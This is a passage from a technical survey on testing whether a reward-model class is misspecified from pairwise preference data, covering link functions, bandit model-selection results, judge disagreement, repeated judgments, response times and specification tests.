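Squared loss can also make a correct reward class look misspecified. It fits the average of y as a linear function of x, but under Bradley–Terry that average is 2σ(θ·x) − 1, which is curved. A larger class can use its extra features to approximate the curve. Suppose the true reward equals the response's length, and judges compare responses of lengths 1 and 0 on half the prompts and lengths 3 and 0 on the other half. The longer response wins with probability 0.731 on the first kind of prompt and 0.953 on the second. The best linear fit under squared loss gives 0.659 and 0.977. Adding length²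 fits both exactly, so G is 0.012 even though the smaller class contains the true reward. With enough comparisons, EstimateResidual would wrongly reject the smaller class.

An analyst could instead fit the smaller class by logistic regression and form the products from its residuals, y minus the model's predicted average. If the smaller class is correct and the link is logistic, the residuals at the true weights average zero for every pair, however large the reward difference. Errors in the fitted weights would still affect the residuals, and the analyst would have to remove that effect, as the GRP test does. The √d rate seems likely to carry over if the smaller class has few features, but no published theorem establishes this.

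### The published result for binary labels

Kong and Valiant also have a method for binary labels, but it estimates the error rate of the best linear classifier instead. It assumes that the inputs are Gaussian and that y = 1 with probability σ(β·x). The analyst averages the same products, uses the known link to convert the average into the length of β, and calculates the error rate from that length. About √d samples are again enough if the features are uncorrelated with equal variance. The method also requires both labels to be equally common, which random ordering ensures.

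Every step assumes the logistic model, so the result measures how strong the signal is if the class is right, but cannot test whether it is. In the running example, the method would find no signal and would correctly estimate that the best linear classifier is wrong half the time. Under the assumed model, the lack of signal would imply that judges choose at random.

Some assumption of this kind is hard to avoid. Kong and Valiant cite a proof that, for arbitrary labels, it is NP-hard (believed to be intractable in the worst case) to tell whether the best linear classifier is 99% accurate or at most 51% accurate. Squared loss avoids this difficulty because the best predictor has a simple formula, but it introduces the problem with the curved link.

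### Classes that are not linear

EstimateResidual relies on linear algebra, so it doesn't apply to a reward network whose features change during training. *Model Selection for Generic Contextual Bandits* (Ghosh, Sankararaman and Ramchandran, 2021) allows any nested sequence of classes, from logistic regression up to large networks. Its algorithm, Adaptive Contextual Bandits (ACB), divides time into periods that double in length. After each period, it fits every class to half of the new data and calculates the squared loss on the other half. It then uses the smallest class whose loss is within a margin of the largest class's loss.

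The largest class serves as the benchmark because Ghosh and colleagues assume it contains the true function. They also assume separation: the best function in any inadequate class differs from the true one by at least some Δ > 0 in average squared error. ACB doesn't require Δ as an input. It selects the right class with high probability once a period contains on the order of log(T)/Δ² rounds, provided that number is also large compared with the logarithm of the number of functions in the largest class.

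In the running example, the pair is the context and the choice is the outcome. The average squared error in the preference probability is 0.036, so 1/Δ² is about 790, before constants and logarithms. A misfit one tenth as large would take a hundred times as many comparisons to detect, partly because ACB's margin allows for the noise in each loss separately. Subtracting the losses comparison by comparison cancels most of the shared noise, so the number of comparisons needed grows only about tenfold.

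Without a known lower limit on Δ, an analyst can't tell whether the algorithm kept the small class because it is adequate or because there was too little data to show that it isn't. Krishnamurthy and Athey developed a similar algorithm in parallel, under the same two assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues can select models without separation for linear bandits, but leave other settings to future work.

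A simpler version in the same paper is closer to how developers collect preference data. It chooses actions at random for the first 2√T rounds, then selects a class and keeps it. With enough rounds, it also finds the right class, but the regret added by selection grows as 1/Δ⁴.

### Estimating the value of the best policy

A learner that knew V*, the highest average reward any policy can achieve, could also test the small class by running a standard algorithm on it and checking whether the results fell clearly short of V*. But V* is hard to estimate without first learning the best policy.

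*Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2023) shows when this is possible. If the context is irrelevant and each of the K actions has its own average reward, estimating the optimal policy's value V* within ε takes on the order of K/ε² samples, so it is no easier than finding the best action. If the reward is linear in d features with a well-behaved covariance, the number of samples can grow as √d. For general contexts, however, the paper's estimator needs a number of samples exponential in 1/ε. An earlier method avoids this exponential growth but works only for Gaussian contexts.

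Their practical alternative needs on the order of √d/ε² samples to estimate an upper bound on V*. The bound is exact if the features are Gaussian and otherwise too high by at most a factor of order √(log K). To compare two nested classes, they bound the difference between the best weights in each. If the smaller class contains the true reward function, both the difference and the bound are zero. This replaces a factor of K^(1/3) in ModCB's leading regret term with √(log K).

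The improvement would matter most to a developer who chooses among very many responses per prompt. Comparisons pose a further obstacle because V* depends on the prompt-level constants, which comparisons do not determine. One could instead estimate only how much better the best response is than some reference response. This difference is arguably more useful than V* because it measures the possible gain from a better reward.

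### Lower bounds and the 2020 open problem

In *Open Problem*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2020) offered $300 for the first answer to either of two questions. One is whether an algorithm can compete with every policy class in a nested sequence at once, with regret that depends on the size of each class rather than the largest, and without assumptions about how rewards are generated. The other is whether, assuming realizability, an algorithm can achieve low regret against only the smallest class that contains the true reward function. A proof that either is impossible would also count.

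Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, answered the question about policy classes, and the answer was no. For any C that the designer chooses, regret against a class Π can be of order

max(C, log|Π|/C)·√T,

and no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. A learner who knew the class would achieve √(log|Π|·T). If log|Π| = 100, that is 10√T. A designer who insists on regret of about √T against the smallest class (C = 1) has to accept 100√T against this one. Choosing C = 10 restores 10√T, but then the smallest class costs 10√T too.

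The impossibility also holds without an adversary. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (2026) restates the construction, which has three actions and two nested policy classes, and notes that it works when contexts and losses are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. For such data, Marinov and Zimmert prove their lower bound only for algorithms that choose a policy before receiving the context.

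Their theorem concerns policies that do not come from a class of reward functions, so it does not settle the realizable case. The positive results for that case require extra conditions. For example, ModCB assumes linear classes and an eigenvalue bound, and ACB assumes separation.

These lower bounds also don't limit a test on a fixed set of comparisons. They arise because a learner gives up reward whenever it gathers evidence about a larger class, but testing comparisons that have already been collected gives up no further reward.

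The trade-off returns when a developer trains a policy, samples new responses from it and asks judges to compare them. The policy avoids responses that the current reward scores badly, so the new data contain little evidence about whether those scores are wrong. ModCB suggests a simple precaution, which is to reserve a few percent of the comparisons for responses sampled from the original reference policy and to run the tests on those.

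### Selection from logged data

Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed dataset, usually a log of states, actions and rewards. The learner often fits a value function, which predicts the total future reward after an action. Held-out loss is much less useful here than for preferences, because the log doesn't contain the correct value. The target for each prediction is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, and the learner has to estimate that value with the same function it is trying to check.

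Xie and Jiang proposed a way around this in 2020 in *Batch Value-Function Approximation with Only Realizability*. Their method, BVFT, compares candidate functions in a pairwise tournament. For each pair, it groups states and actions so that both functions are nearly constant within each group, then checks whether one candidate's predictions match their targets on average in each group. A candidate's score is its worst result against any rival. The true value function matches its targets in every group, apart from sampling noise, so it does well against all rivals.

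The grouping also works for comparisons, although this too is an inference. Given two candidate rewards, we can group the comparisons by the pair of probabilities the candidates predict, then check one candidate's prediction against the win rate in each group. In the running example, the linear candidate predicts 0.5 throughout. If the rival is 2 × length − length² and the longer response comes first, the groups are the three pair types, and the linear candidate is off by 0.231 in two of them. If the rival is length itself, the groups are the one-step and the two-step pairs. The linear candidate passes because the longer response wins half the time in both groups.

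Lee, Tucker, Nachum and Dai studied how to choose among linear classes for a bandit with logged data in *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (2021). They identify three sources of error: the approximation error of the class, its complexity, and how well the log covers the actions the chosen policy would take. No algorithm can trade off all three as well as someone who knew the best class in advance, but near-optimal guarantees are possible for any two. Preference data have the same coverage problem, since a class can fit every sampled pair and still be wrong about the responses a trained policy produces.

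*Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a later paper by the same researchers and Brunskill, eliminates classes one at a time with a one-sided test. The final policy's error scales with the complexity of the smallest "complete" class. A class is complete if updating any member toward its own targets gives another member, which is a stronger condition than realizability. For single responses, there is no next state and the judge's choice is the target, so ordinary held-out comparison can select a class with fewer assumptions.

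### Learning with a class that is known to be wrong

Some bandit algorithms tolerate misspecification instead of testing for it. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reports that when the best linear function is within ε of the truth everywhere, earlier algorithms have regret of order d√T + ε√d·T. The second term grows by the same amount every round, so the average regret per round never falls to zero. The paper avoids this by assuming that the approximation error shrinks for actions close to the best one. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) measures misspecification uniformly, as in the earlier analyses, and also has an additional error term.

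Hong and colleagues prove that misspecification of size ζ adds regret of order Tζ² in their setting. But their algorithm needs ζ as an input to decide how much to explore. These papers describe how much regret a given amount of misspecification adds, and an analyst with preference data first needs to estimate that amount.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) is closer to model selection. It considers a learner who wants to find one good action using nested linear classes that may all be misspecified. With d features and misspecification level γ(d), the learner can find an action within order √d·γ(d) of the best. Adding features never increases γ(d), but it does increase √d, so it can weaken this guarantee. The goal is to find a class rich enough to identify an action within ε of the best, which need not contain the true reward function.

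Work on dueling bandits, in which the learner chooses two actions and observes only which one wins, mostly avoids model selection by starting with a larger reward class. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) argues that linear and kernel classes may be too restrictive and assumes the reward belongs to a rich, generic class. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also allows general classes but assumes the Bradley–Terry model. There seems to be no published counterpart of ModCB for dueling bandits.

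Zhang, Li and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, note that lopsided comparisons provide little information about the size of a reward difference. Earlier sample-size bounds contain the factor 1/σ′(Δ), where Δ is the largest reward difference. This factor is about 5 when Δ is 1 and about 150 when Δ is 5. The algorithm from Zhang, Li and colleagues avoids this factor by choosing each opponent carefully.

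### When the largest class is wrong too

ModCB and ACB assume that the largest class is adequate and test whether a smaller one would do as well. If the largest class is also inadequate, the comparison may still show that it improves on the smaller one, but a gap of zero doesn't show that either class is adequate.

In the 0.6 cycle, for example, no reward predicts the choices better than a coin flip. So the square loss gap between the linear class and any larger class of rewards is zero, and EstimateResidual would keep the linear class no matter how many comparisons it received.

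Bandit algorithms also aim for low regret, whereas an analyst may want to know whether a class contains the true reward. Foster and colleagues tested ModCB on simulated data with two actions and 1,000 features, of which the first ten were enough to predict the reward. ModCB usually moved to a class with more than ten features. In some runs it stayed with a class that had fewer than ten and learned a nearly optimal policy faster. On average it had lower regret than a version of its base algorithm that was given the right class from the start. But it would have failed to detect misspecification in the runs where it stayed with a class that was too small.

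## Which failures stay hidden however many comparisons are collected?

Some failures can't be detected from any number of comparisons, because a situation with the failure and one without it give the same preference probability for every pair that judges see. As Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, any test for telling two such situations apart is wrong at least half the time in one of them. A small amount of a different kind of data often helps where more comparisons of the same kind can't. The earlier judges whose preferences flip between neighboring cells are a different case, since their probabilities do differ from the null model's and a large enough sample would reveal the difference.

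### Responses that nobody compared

In the running example, the collector who sampled only length 1 against length 0 got θ = 1 and a perfect fit. The fitted reward agrees with the true one on that pair, so the linear class passes every test on held-out comparisons. But the fitted reward extrapolates to 2 at length 2, where the true reward is 0.

The error matters once a developer trains a model on the fitted reward. Suppose the comparisons came from an older model that never wrote responses of length 2, and the new model initially chooses each length a third of the time. With β = 1, training on the fitted reward raises the share of length-2 responses to 67%. The average true reward falls from 0.33 to 0.24, whereas training on the true reward would raise it to 0.58.

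Latham and Moharrami describe this problem in terms of weights. If a direction v is orthogonal to every sampled feature difference, adding a multiple of v to the weights changes no comparison probability. For a class with features length and length², comparing length 1 with length 0 gives a feature difference of (1, 1), so v can be (1, −1). The linear reward has weights (1, 0), and adding v gives (2, −1), the weights of the true reward.

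Their theorems rule out such directions by assuming that the sampled feature differences span the whole feature space. An analyst can check this only for the features in the class. The linear class passes the check with the wrong reward because its one feature varies in the one sampled pair. Latham and Moharrami also assume that the reference policy can produce every response, and give no guarantee for responses it never produces.

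The smallest remedy is to add one more pair, such as 2 against 1. The linear reward predicts that length 2 wins with probability 0.731, while the true probability is 0.269, so the majority of 11 judgments identifies the right reward about 95% of the time. With real text, knowing which pair to add is harder. The most important responses are those the trained policy will favor, which the developer may not see until training has started.

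### One reference response for every comparison

Comparisons can't identify the link function if judges compare each response to a prompt only with the same reference response, as in benchmarks that report win rates against a fixed baseline. These comparisons contain no cycles, so any continuous link F that rises from 0 to 1 can fit them. The fit is exact if the reference has a reward of 0 and each other response has a reward of F⁻¹(its win rate). Data with one pair per prompt also contain no cycles, so they can't identify the link either.

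Take two responses, one that beats the reference 70% of the time and one that beats it 90% of the time.

| Link | Reward at a 70% win rate | Reward at a 90% win rate | Ratio | Predicted win rate of the better response over the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 2.197 | 2.59 | 79.4% |
| Normal | 0.524 | 1.282 | 2.44 | 77.6% |

If these responses are 1 and 2.44 units longer than the reference, the linear reward class θ × length is exactly right for Thurstone judges and wrong for Bradley–Terry judges. A logistic fit that matches the 70% would predict 88.8% instead of 90%. If the responses are 1 and 2.59 units longer, the reverse is true. So whether the class is misspecified depends on the link, and we can't test the link with these comparisons.

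Every increasing link ranks the responses in the same order, so a developer who only wants to pick the best response can use any of them. The choice of link matters when training trades reward against divergence from the reference policy, because the link affects the size of the rewards and therefore how far the policy moves.

The smallest addition is to have judges compare the two responses with each other. The logistic and normal links predict win rates for that pair less than two percentage points apart, so telling the links apart 80% of the time would take roughly 3,900 judgments of the pair, even if the analyst already knew the other two win rates exactly. Those judgments would only decide between these two links. Many other increasing links fit all three win rates, each with its own rewards, and ruling them out requires comparing more pairs.

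### Attributes that the class leaves out

Under Thurstone's model, a judge prefers the first response if θ·x + ε is positive, where x is the difference in features and ε is standard normal noise. Suppose judges also care about accuracy, which the class omits, and let u be its contribution to the reward difference. If u is normal with mean 0 and variance s², and independent of x across the sampled pairs, then u + ε is simply normal noise with variance 1 + s². The probability that the judge prefers the first response, given x, is

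Φ(θ·x / √(1 + s²)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This is again Thurstone's model, with smaller weights. With s = 1, a weight of 1 on length becomes 0.71. An analyst who sees only lengths gets the same probabilities from judges who weight length by 1 and also value accuracy as from judges who weight length by 0.71 and value nothing else.

With a logistic link, the match is very close but not exact. For s = 1, a model with a weight of about 0.85 and no missing attribute gives probabilities within half a percentage point of the correct ones for reward differences up to 3.

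The omission becomes harmful when training breaks the independence between length and accuracy. Suppose the policy learns to write responses that are one unit longer but inaccurate enough to lose two units of reward. Judges who value only length would welcome this change, but those who also value accuracy would object.

An auditor who sees only the features in the class can't tell these two kinds of judge apart. One who reads the full text can score each response for accuracy and then use the existing judgments to distinguish them. When two responses are equally long and one scores one unit higher on accuracy, judges who value accuracy prefer the more accurate response 84% of the time, while judges who don't value accuracy prefer it 50% of the time. About 15 such comparisons would usually be enough to show the difference.

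If the auditor doesn't know what attribute to look for, repeated judgments can show that something is missing, but not what it is. For s = 1, the win probabilities of equal-length pairs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so two judgments of the same pair agree two thirds of the time. If only length mattered, they would agree half the time.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judgments but is not an input to the reward model. Some hidden context, such as the day of the week, cannot be recovered from the text, so the collector would have to record it. Hidden context also includes the judges' instructions. Part of HH-RLHF comes from judges choosing the more helpful response and part from judges choosing the more harmless one, and merging the parts discards which instruction applied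 to each comparison. Even the noise in Thurstone's model, which is each judge's momentary error in assessing each response, can be treated as hidden context.

To deal with hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of rewards to each response instead of a single number. On HH-RLHF, this method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without labels marking it. Penalizing responses whose reward was uncertain also made the model much less likely to prefer answers obtained by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The method still uses only the comparisons, so it can't separate situations with identical preference probabilities. In those cases, its results depend on the form of distribution the analyst assumed.

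### Judges who want opposite things

Suppose half the judges have a reward of length and the other half a reward of −length. For any pair, the longer response wins with probability

½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½,

where d is the difference in length. Judges who are all indifferent to length would produce the same comparisons. A reward of zero fits both cases exactly, so the linear class passes any test, even though in one of them no single reward describes anybody.

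Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) use this construction in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* to prove that one comparison per judge can't identify how preferences vary across judges, however many judges there are. They assume each judge has a linear reward with their own weights θ. The example extends to less symmetric populations, because the choice probabilities of any group with weights θ and an equally large group with weights −θ always average to one half.

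A third possible cause of an even split is that judges have no preference but have to choose anyway. Saravanan and colleagues analyze all three cases, assuming that a judge with no preference flips a fair coin. The table shows what an analyst would see in the purest version of each case.

| Judges | Two different judges agree | One judge agrees with their earlier choice | Judges abstain when allowed |
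|---|---|---|---|
| All choose at random between responses they find close | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous comparisons show only the even split. A second judgment of the same pair by the same judge is the smallest addition that reveals a lasting disagreement. With a choice of the first response coded as +1 and of the second as −1, τ is the variance across judges of each judge's average choice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ equals the covariance between two judgments by one judge. It is also twice the difference between how often different judges disagree and how often one judge disagrees with themselves. For the two groups with opposite preferences about length, different judges disagree on the pair 1 against 0 50% of the time and one judge disagrees with themselves 39.3%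 of the time, so τ is 0.21. If every judge were indifferent, τ would be 0.

Repeated comparisons can't distinguish random choice from a lack of preference, so the collector also has to let judges abstain. The ambiguity also affects uneven splits. If 70% of the judgments favor one response, as many as 60% of judges could have no preference and split evenly, while the other 40% all prefer that response.

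Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on simulated data. Their theory also assumes that a judge's two choices are related only through the judge's lasting taste. This assumption fails if judges remember their earlier answers.

### Choosing the best of three

A developer who can't identify judges or contact them again can ask each one to choose the best of three responses. Suppose the responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2. Judges who like length choose them with probabilities 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and judges who dislike it have the same probabilities in reverse. If the two groups are the same size, the pooled probabilities are 0.378, 0.245 and 0.378, whereas indifferent judges would choose each response a third of the time. About 210 choices would give an 80% chance of detecting that judges choose the middle response less than a third of the time.

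The general theorem comes from economics, where researchers have long used models with varying weights to study consumer choice. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices among several options can determine the entire distribution of weights without assuming its shape. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for judges of language models. With infinitely many judges and one choice from each, the distribution is unique under four conditions:

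1. Each judge chooses from at least three responses.
2. The distribution of weights has finite moments that don't grow too quickly. If m_l is the average of ‖θ‖^l, the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over l must be infinite. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy this.
3. The features of each response vary over an open set that contains zero.
4. The weights are independent of the features, so what a judge sees doesn't depend on what that judge likes.

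Fox and colleagues need only local variation in the features, less than earlier proofs required. But text is discrete, so the features of real responses never fill an open set, and the third condition can hold only approximately. The fourth condition probably fails when people write their own prompts, because what they ask is likely related to what they like.

The theorem also assumes that every judge's reward is linear. Judges who share the rewards 0.434, 0 and 0.434 for lengths 0, 1 and 2 would choose among the three with the same pooled probabilities as the two opposed groups. An analyst who isn't sure that rewards are linear therefore can't tell from these three-way choices alone whether the judges disagree or the reward is curved. Adding pairwise comparisons would separate the two explanations, because length 0 would beat length 1 in 60.7% of comparisons under the shared reward and 50%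 with the opposed groups. Chidambaram and colleagues leave the extension beyond linear rewards as an open question.

They also tested three-way choices on simulated judges with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each judge made one choice between phrases from a personality test. An algorithm sorted the judges into types and trained a separate policy for each type. For the two opposed personalities, the best policies predicted preferences with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy after training on pairs, and 58.4% for both after training on three-way choices. Training with the true personality labels gave 76.0% and 77.3%. Three-way choices therefore recovered only part of the missing information. Some of the gain may have come from the fact that a choice among three carries more information than a choice between two.

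More comparisons from each judge would also work. If the feature differences a judge sees span the feature space, the judge's log-odds determine the judge's weights. This takes at least as many different pairs per judge as there are features, which is 4,096 for a linear head on LLaMA 7B.

### Average preference

When judges disagree, pooled comparisons also don't provide a reward that represents their average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when hidden context affects the judgments, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. The result assumes unlimited data, an unrestricted reward and equal sampling of all pairs.

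*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) illustrates the consequences with two equally common types of judge. One type gives responses A and B rewards of 6 and 1, and the other gives them 3 and 9. B has the higher average reward and wins slightly more than half the comparisons. Adding a response C with a reward of 2 for everyone puts A ahead of B in Borda count, because C often beats B among judges of the first type. An analyst could detect that no single reward fits all three responses, because the log-odds around the cycle sum to about 1.25 in absolute value instead of zero, but could not detect this from comparisons of A and B alone.

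For example, suppose 80% of judges give B a reward 0.5 higher than A's, and the other 20% give it a reward 3 lower. B's average reward is 0.2 lower than A's, but B wins 50.7% of the comparisons. B would also win 50.7% if every judge gave it a reward 0.03 higher than A's. The comparisons look the same in both cases, even though B's average reward is lower than A's in the first and higher in the second.

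Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repeats solve this problem. If Δ is the smallest difference in average reward between any two items, each judge has to judge the same pair on the same task about log(1/Δ) times, up to a constant. Fewer repeats are not enough in the worst case, no matter how many judges take part. One of their methods rests on the series

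log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ_k (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

If a judge prefers the first response with probability p, then k independent judgments all favor the first with probability p^k and all favor the second with probability (1 − p)^k. So k judgments from one judge give an unbiased estimate of the kth term. With d judgments per judge, the analyst can estimate the first d terms and average them over judges. The remaining error shrinks exponentially in d if rewards are bounded.

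In the 80–20 example, the estimated average advantage of B is 0.015 with one judgment per judge and 0.022 with two. The second judgment can't correct the sign because p² − (1 − p)² equals p − (1 − p), which makes the second term half the first. The estimate turns negative, as it should, at four judgments, but at five it is only −0.018, still far from −0.2, because the series converges slowly for a preference as strong as the minority's.

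Aiyer and Shao assume a logistic link with a known scale. Repeated judgments reveal each judge's preference probabilities, and the link converts these into rewards, so an error in the link could change the average reward. Data with enough judgments from each judge are also scarce. They note that Chatbot Arena had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, fewer than three per user. They describe an algorithm that randomizes how many times each judge repeats a judgment. This keeps the average number of judgments per judge constant as Δ shrinks, though some judges still have to give many.

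### What response times add

Response times give information about how strong a preference is without requiring another judgment. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that they cost almost nothing to collect. The standard model in psychology is the drift–diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries and triggers a choice. The stronger the preference, the faster the evidence drifts toward the boundary for the preferred response.

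With a drift of v, boundaries at a and −a, and noise of unit variance, the probability of choosing the first response is σ(2av). This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference of 2av. If choices are coded as +1 and −1, then

average choice = tanh(av), average decision time = (a/v)·tanh(av).

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a simplified diffusion model to turn estimating a linear reward into a linear regression. In this model, the expected choice (coded as ±1) divided by the expected decision time equals v/a, where v is the drift rate and a is the decision threshold. This ratio is proportional to the reward difference, so the regression avoids the nonlinear link function that can make squared loss reject a correct reward class.

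Response times can also separate opposed judges from indifferent ones. Under the drift–diffusion model, judges with reward differences of 3 and −3 take 60% as long to decide as indifferent judges, on average. But indifferent judges who are less careful, with decision boundaries 22% closer together, would be just as fast. To tell the two groups apart by average times, the analyst needs to know how careful the judges are, for example from their times on other pairs.

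The simple ratio is not enough to estimate an average preference across different judges. In the 80–20 example, dividing the pooled average choice by the pooled average time still gives B a small advantage. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) studies how to estimate the average drift when each judge has their own drift and appears only once.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer showed in 2021 that response times can reveal which option is better even when the link is unspecified. Let z be the strength of preference at the moment of choice, positive if it favors the first response, and suppose only that stronger preferences lead to faster choices. Then the choices made before any given time are those where |z| exceeds some c. If, for every cutoff time, the first response wins at least half of the choices made before it, then P(z > c) is at least P(z < −c) for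 every c. The average of z is the integral of the difference between these probabilities over c from 0 to infinity, so it can't be negative.

In the 80–20 example, B wins slightly more choices overall, but the fastest choices favor A because the minority strongly prefers it. The condition fails for both responses, so the analyst can't tell which has the higher average reward without assuming more about how response time depends on preference strength. But the analyst at least knows not to treat B's narrow majority as evidence of a higher average reward.

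*ResponseRank* (2025) provides some support for using times in this way, reporting that response times often correlate with reward differences that models have learned from choices alone. But judges also take longer to read longer responses, and length is the feature under test in the running example. Unless the analyst separates reading time from decision time, the extra reading time alone could make a reward that depends on length look different.

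### Mistakes that all judges share

Suppose the developer wants the rewards of 0, 1 and 0 because the second unit of length is padding. The judges don't notice the padding and choose as if the reward were the length. The linear class then fits exactly with θ = 1. The comparisons would be the same if the developer did want longer responses.

Under the definition of realizability used so far, this class isn't misspecified, because it contains the reward that governs the judges' choices. A test of the class should therefore pass it. The mistake is that the judges reward something different from what the developer wants, and none of their comparisons depends on what the developer wants.

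Repeats, three-way choices and response times don't help here, because judges who can't see the padding will overlook it each time, perhaps quickly and confidently. Mistakes that differ from judge to judge are easier to find, since repeated judgments can reveal them as noise or lasting disagreement. Deliberate misreporting can be as hard to detect as a shared mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that judges can have an incentive to misstate their preferences to influence the learned reward. A judge who does this consistently produces the same data as one who actually holds the stated preferences.

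The smallest addition is a better-informed judgment of a pair on which the two rewards disagree. Judges who recognized the padding would prefer length 2 to length 1 with probability 0.269 instead of 0.731, so 11 of their judgments would again be enough about 95% of the time. Where questions have verifiable answers, as in some of Wang and colleagues' test sets, an answer key can replace the informed judges. For other questions, a developer could give some judges more time, expert training or tools for checking claims, and compare their choices with those of the original judges. If the better-informed judges also overlook the padding, the two sets of choices will match and the mistake will stay hidden.

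## If a test rejects, what is wrong and how much does it matter?

A rejection shows that some assumption is false but not which one, and the possible faults need different remedies. With enough comparisons, a test will also reject a class whose errors are too small to matter. An analyst therefore has to find both the cause and the size of the misfit.

### An order of diagnosis

It makes sense to test the broadest model first, because if no single reward fits the comparisons, there is no point in looking for a better reward class.

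1. Check the single-reward restrictions on prompts that have at least three responses and repeated judgments. A Condorcet cycle means that no reward fits the pooled judgments under any increasing link. If the log-odds around a cycle don't sum to zero but there is no Condorcet cycle, a different link may fit.
2. Keep the class and change the link, either to the normal one or to an increasing curve estimated from the data. If the misfit disappears, the class may be adequate.
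3. Restore the logistic link and enlarge the class. If the larger class predicts held-out comparisons clearly better and now passes the test, the original class was probably too small.
4. Fit the original class separately to each judge or group of judges. If it fits each group but not the pooled data, the judges probably disagree.

Datasets with one pair per prompt contain no cycles, so the analyst has to skip step 1. Passing step 1 is weak evidence unless there are many judgments, since detecting the 0.6 cycle takes about 200 judgments on a single prompt.

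A change at one step can also compensate for a different fault. Suppose half the judges ignore length and the other half have a reward of 2 × length. The longer response wins 69.0% of comparisons when the lengths differ by 1 and 74.1% when they differ by 2. With a logistic link, the linear class can't fit both rates, because the first requires θ = 0.80 and the second requires θ = 0.53. But a link that equals 0.690 at a difference of 1 and 0.741 at a difference of 2 fits perfectly. An analyst who stopped at step 2 would blame the link and miss that half the judges ignore length. If the data identify the judges, it is safer to split by judge before changing the link.

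Enlarging the class can hide a wrong link in the same way. Suppose the judges follow Thurstone's model, the reward equals the length, and the data only compare length 1 with length 0 and length 2 with length 0. A logistic model with weights of 1.46 on length and 0.21 on length² fits both pairs, so the reward looks nonlinear in length. Comparing length 2 with length 1 would expose the mistake, because the model predicts that length 2 wins with probability 0.890, while the true probability is 0.841.

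Fitting a separate reward to each judge can hide a reward class that is too small. In the running example, if one judge compared only 1 with 0 and another compared only 2 with 1, separate fits would give θ = 1 and θ = −1. The judges would seem to have opposite preferences, although they share one curved reward. Assigning pairs to judges at random prevents this.

### The cost of isolating the link

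Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with a known probability of 0.7. The logistic link predicts that A beats C with probability 0.845, and the normal link predicts 0.853. Telling these apart 80% of the time takes about 15,000 judgments of A against C, and more if the analyst also has to estimate the other two probabilities.

Stronger preferences make the links easier to distinguish. If the two known probabilities are 0.841, as in the earlier example with Thurstone judges, about 1,600 judgments are enough to tell the links apart. But a few dozen comparisons can be enough to reject the linear class in the running example. So if a test rejects a class after a few hundred comparisons, the difference between a logistic and a normal link is unlikely to be the reason.

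Other errors in the link can be much larger. If judges choose at random 10% of the time, a response with a reward advantage of 5 wins with probability 0.944 instead of 0.993. If the analyst knows the reward difference, about 50 judgments of such a pair would usually reveal the random choices. An analyst can therefore check for careless judging by including a few comparisons with an obvious winner.

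### Reweighting the sampled pairs

Changing the mix of sampled pairs usually changes the fitted reward if the reward class is wrong, but not if the class is correct, apart from noise. An analyst can check this without new data by reweighting the existing comparisons in the log loss and refitting the reward.

Take only the pairs 1 against 0 and 2 against 1 from the running example. With 90% of the weight on 1 against 0, the best θ satisfies

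σ(θ) = 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.685,

which gives θ = 0.78. Reversing the weights gives θ = −0.78. If the class also includes length², both weightings give rewards of 0, 1 and 0. With equal numbers of the two pairs, roughly 35 comparisons would be enough to detect the change in θ 80% of the time.

In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja and colleagues (2016) use this property as a definition, calling a fitted quantity well specified if it has the same value under every input distribution that suffices to determine it. To test this, they fit the model under two weightings of the data and use the bootstrap (resampling the data and refitting many times) to judge whether the two fits differ by more than sampling noise. They credit the idea to Halbert White, who described such a test for least squares in 1980.

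The weights can depend on the prompt and the two responses but not on which response won. Weighting each comparison by the length of the winner, for example, would change the preference probabilities, so the test could reject even a correct class.

Buja and colleagues also plot how a coefficient changes as the center of the weights moves across the range of its variable. In data on homelessness in Los Angeles, the coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was negative in areas where that percentage was low and positive where it was high. A similar plot for the running example, with weights centered on the average length of each pair, would show θ falling from positive to negative. *maars* (2021) describes an R package that draws these plots for least-squares regression.

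Leaving out some comparisons is the same as giving them zero weight. *Specification Tests in Econometrics* (Hausman, 1978) introduced a test that can compare the resulting estimate with the estimate from all the data. If the model is correct, the full-data estimate is as precise as possible, so the variance of the difference between the two estimates equals the difference between their variances. In the running example, fitting all 300 comparisons gives θ = 0 with a standard error of 0.082, and fitting only the 100 comparisons of 1 against 0 gives θ = 1 with a standard error of 0.226. The test statistic is 1²/(0.226² − 0.082²), or about 22.5, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84.

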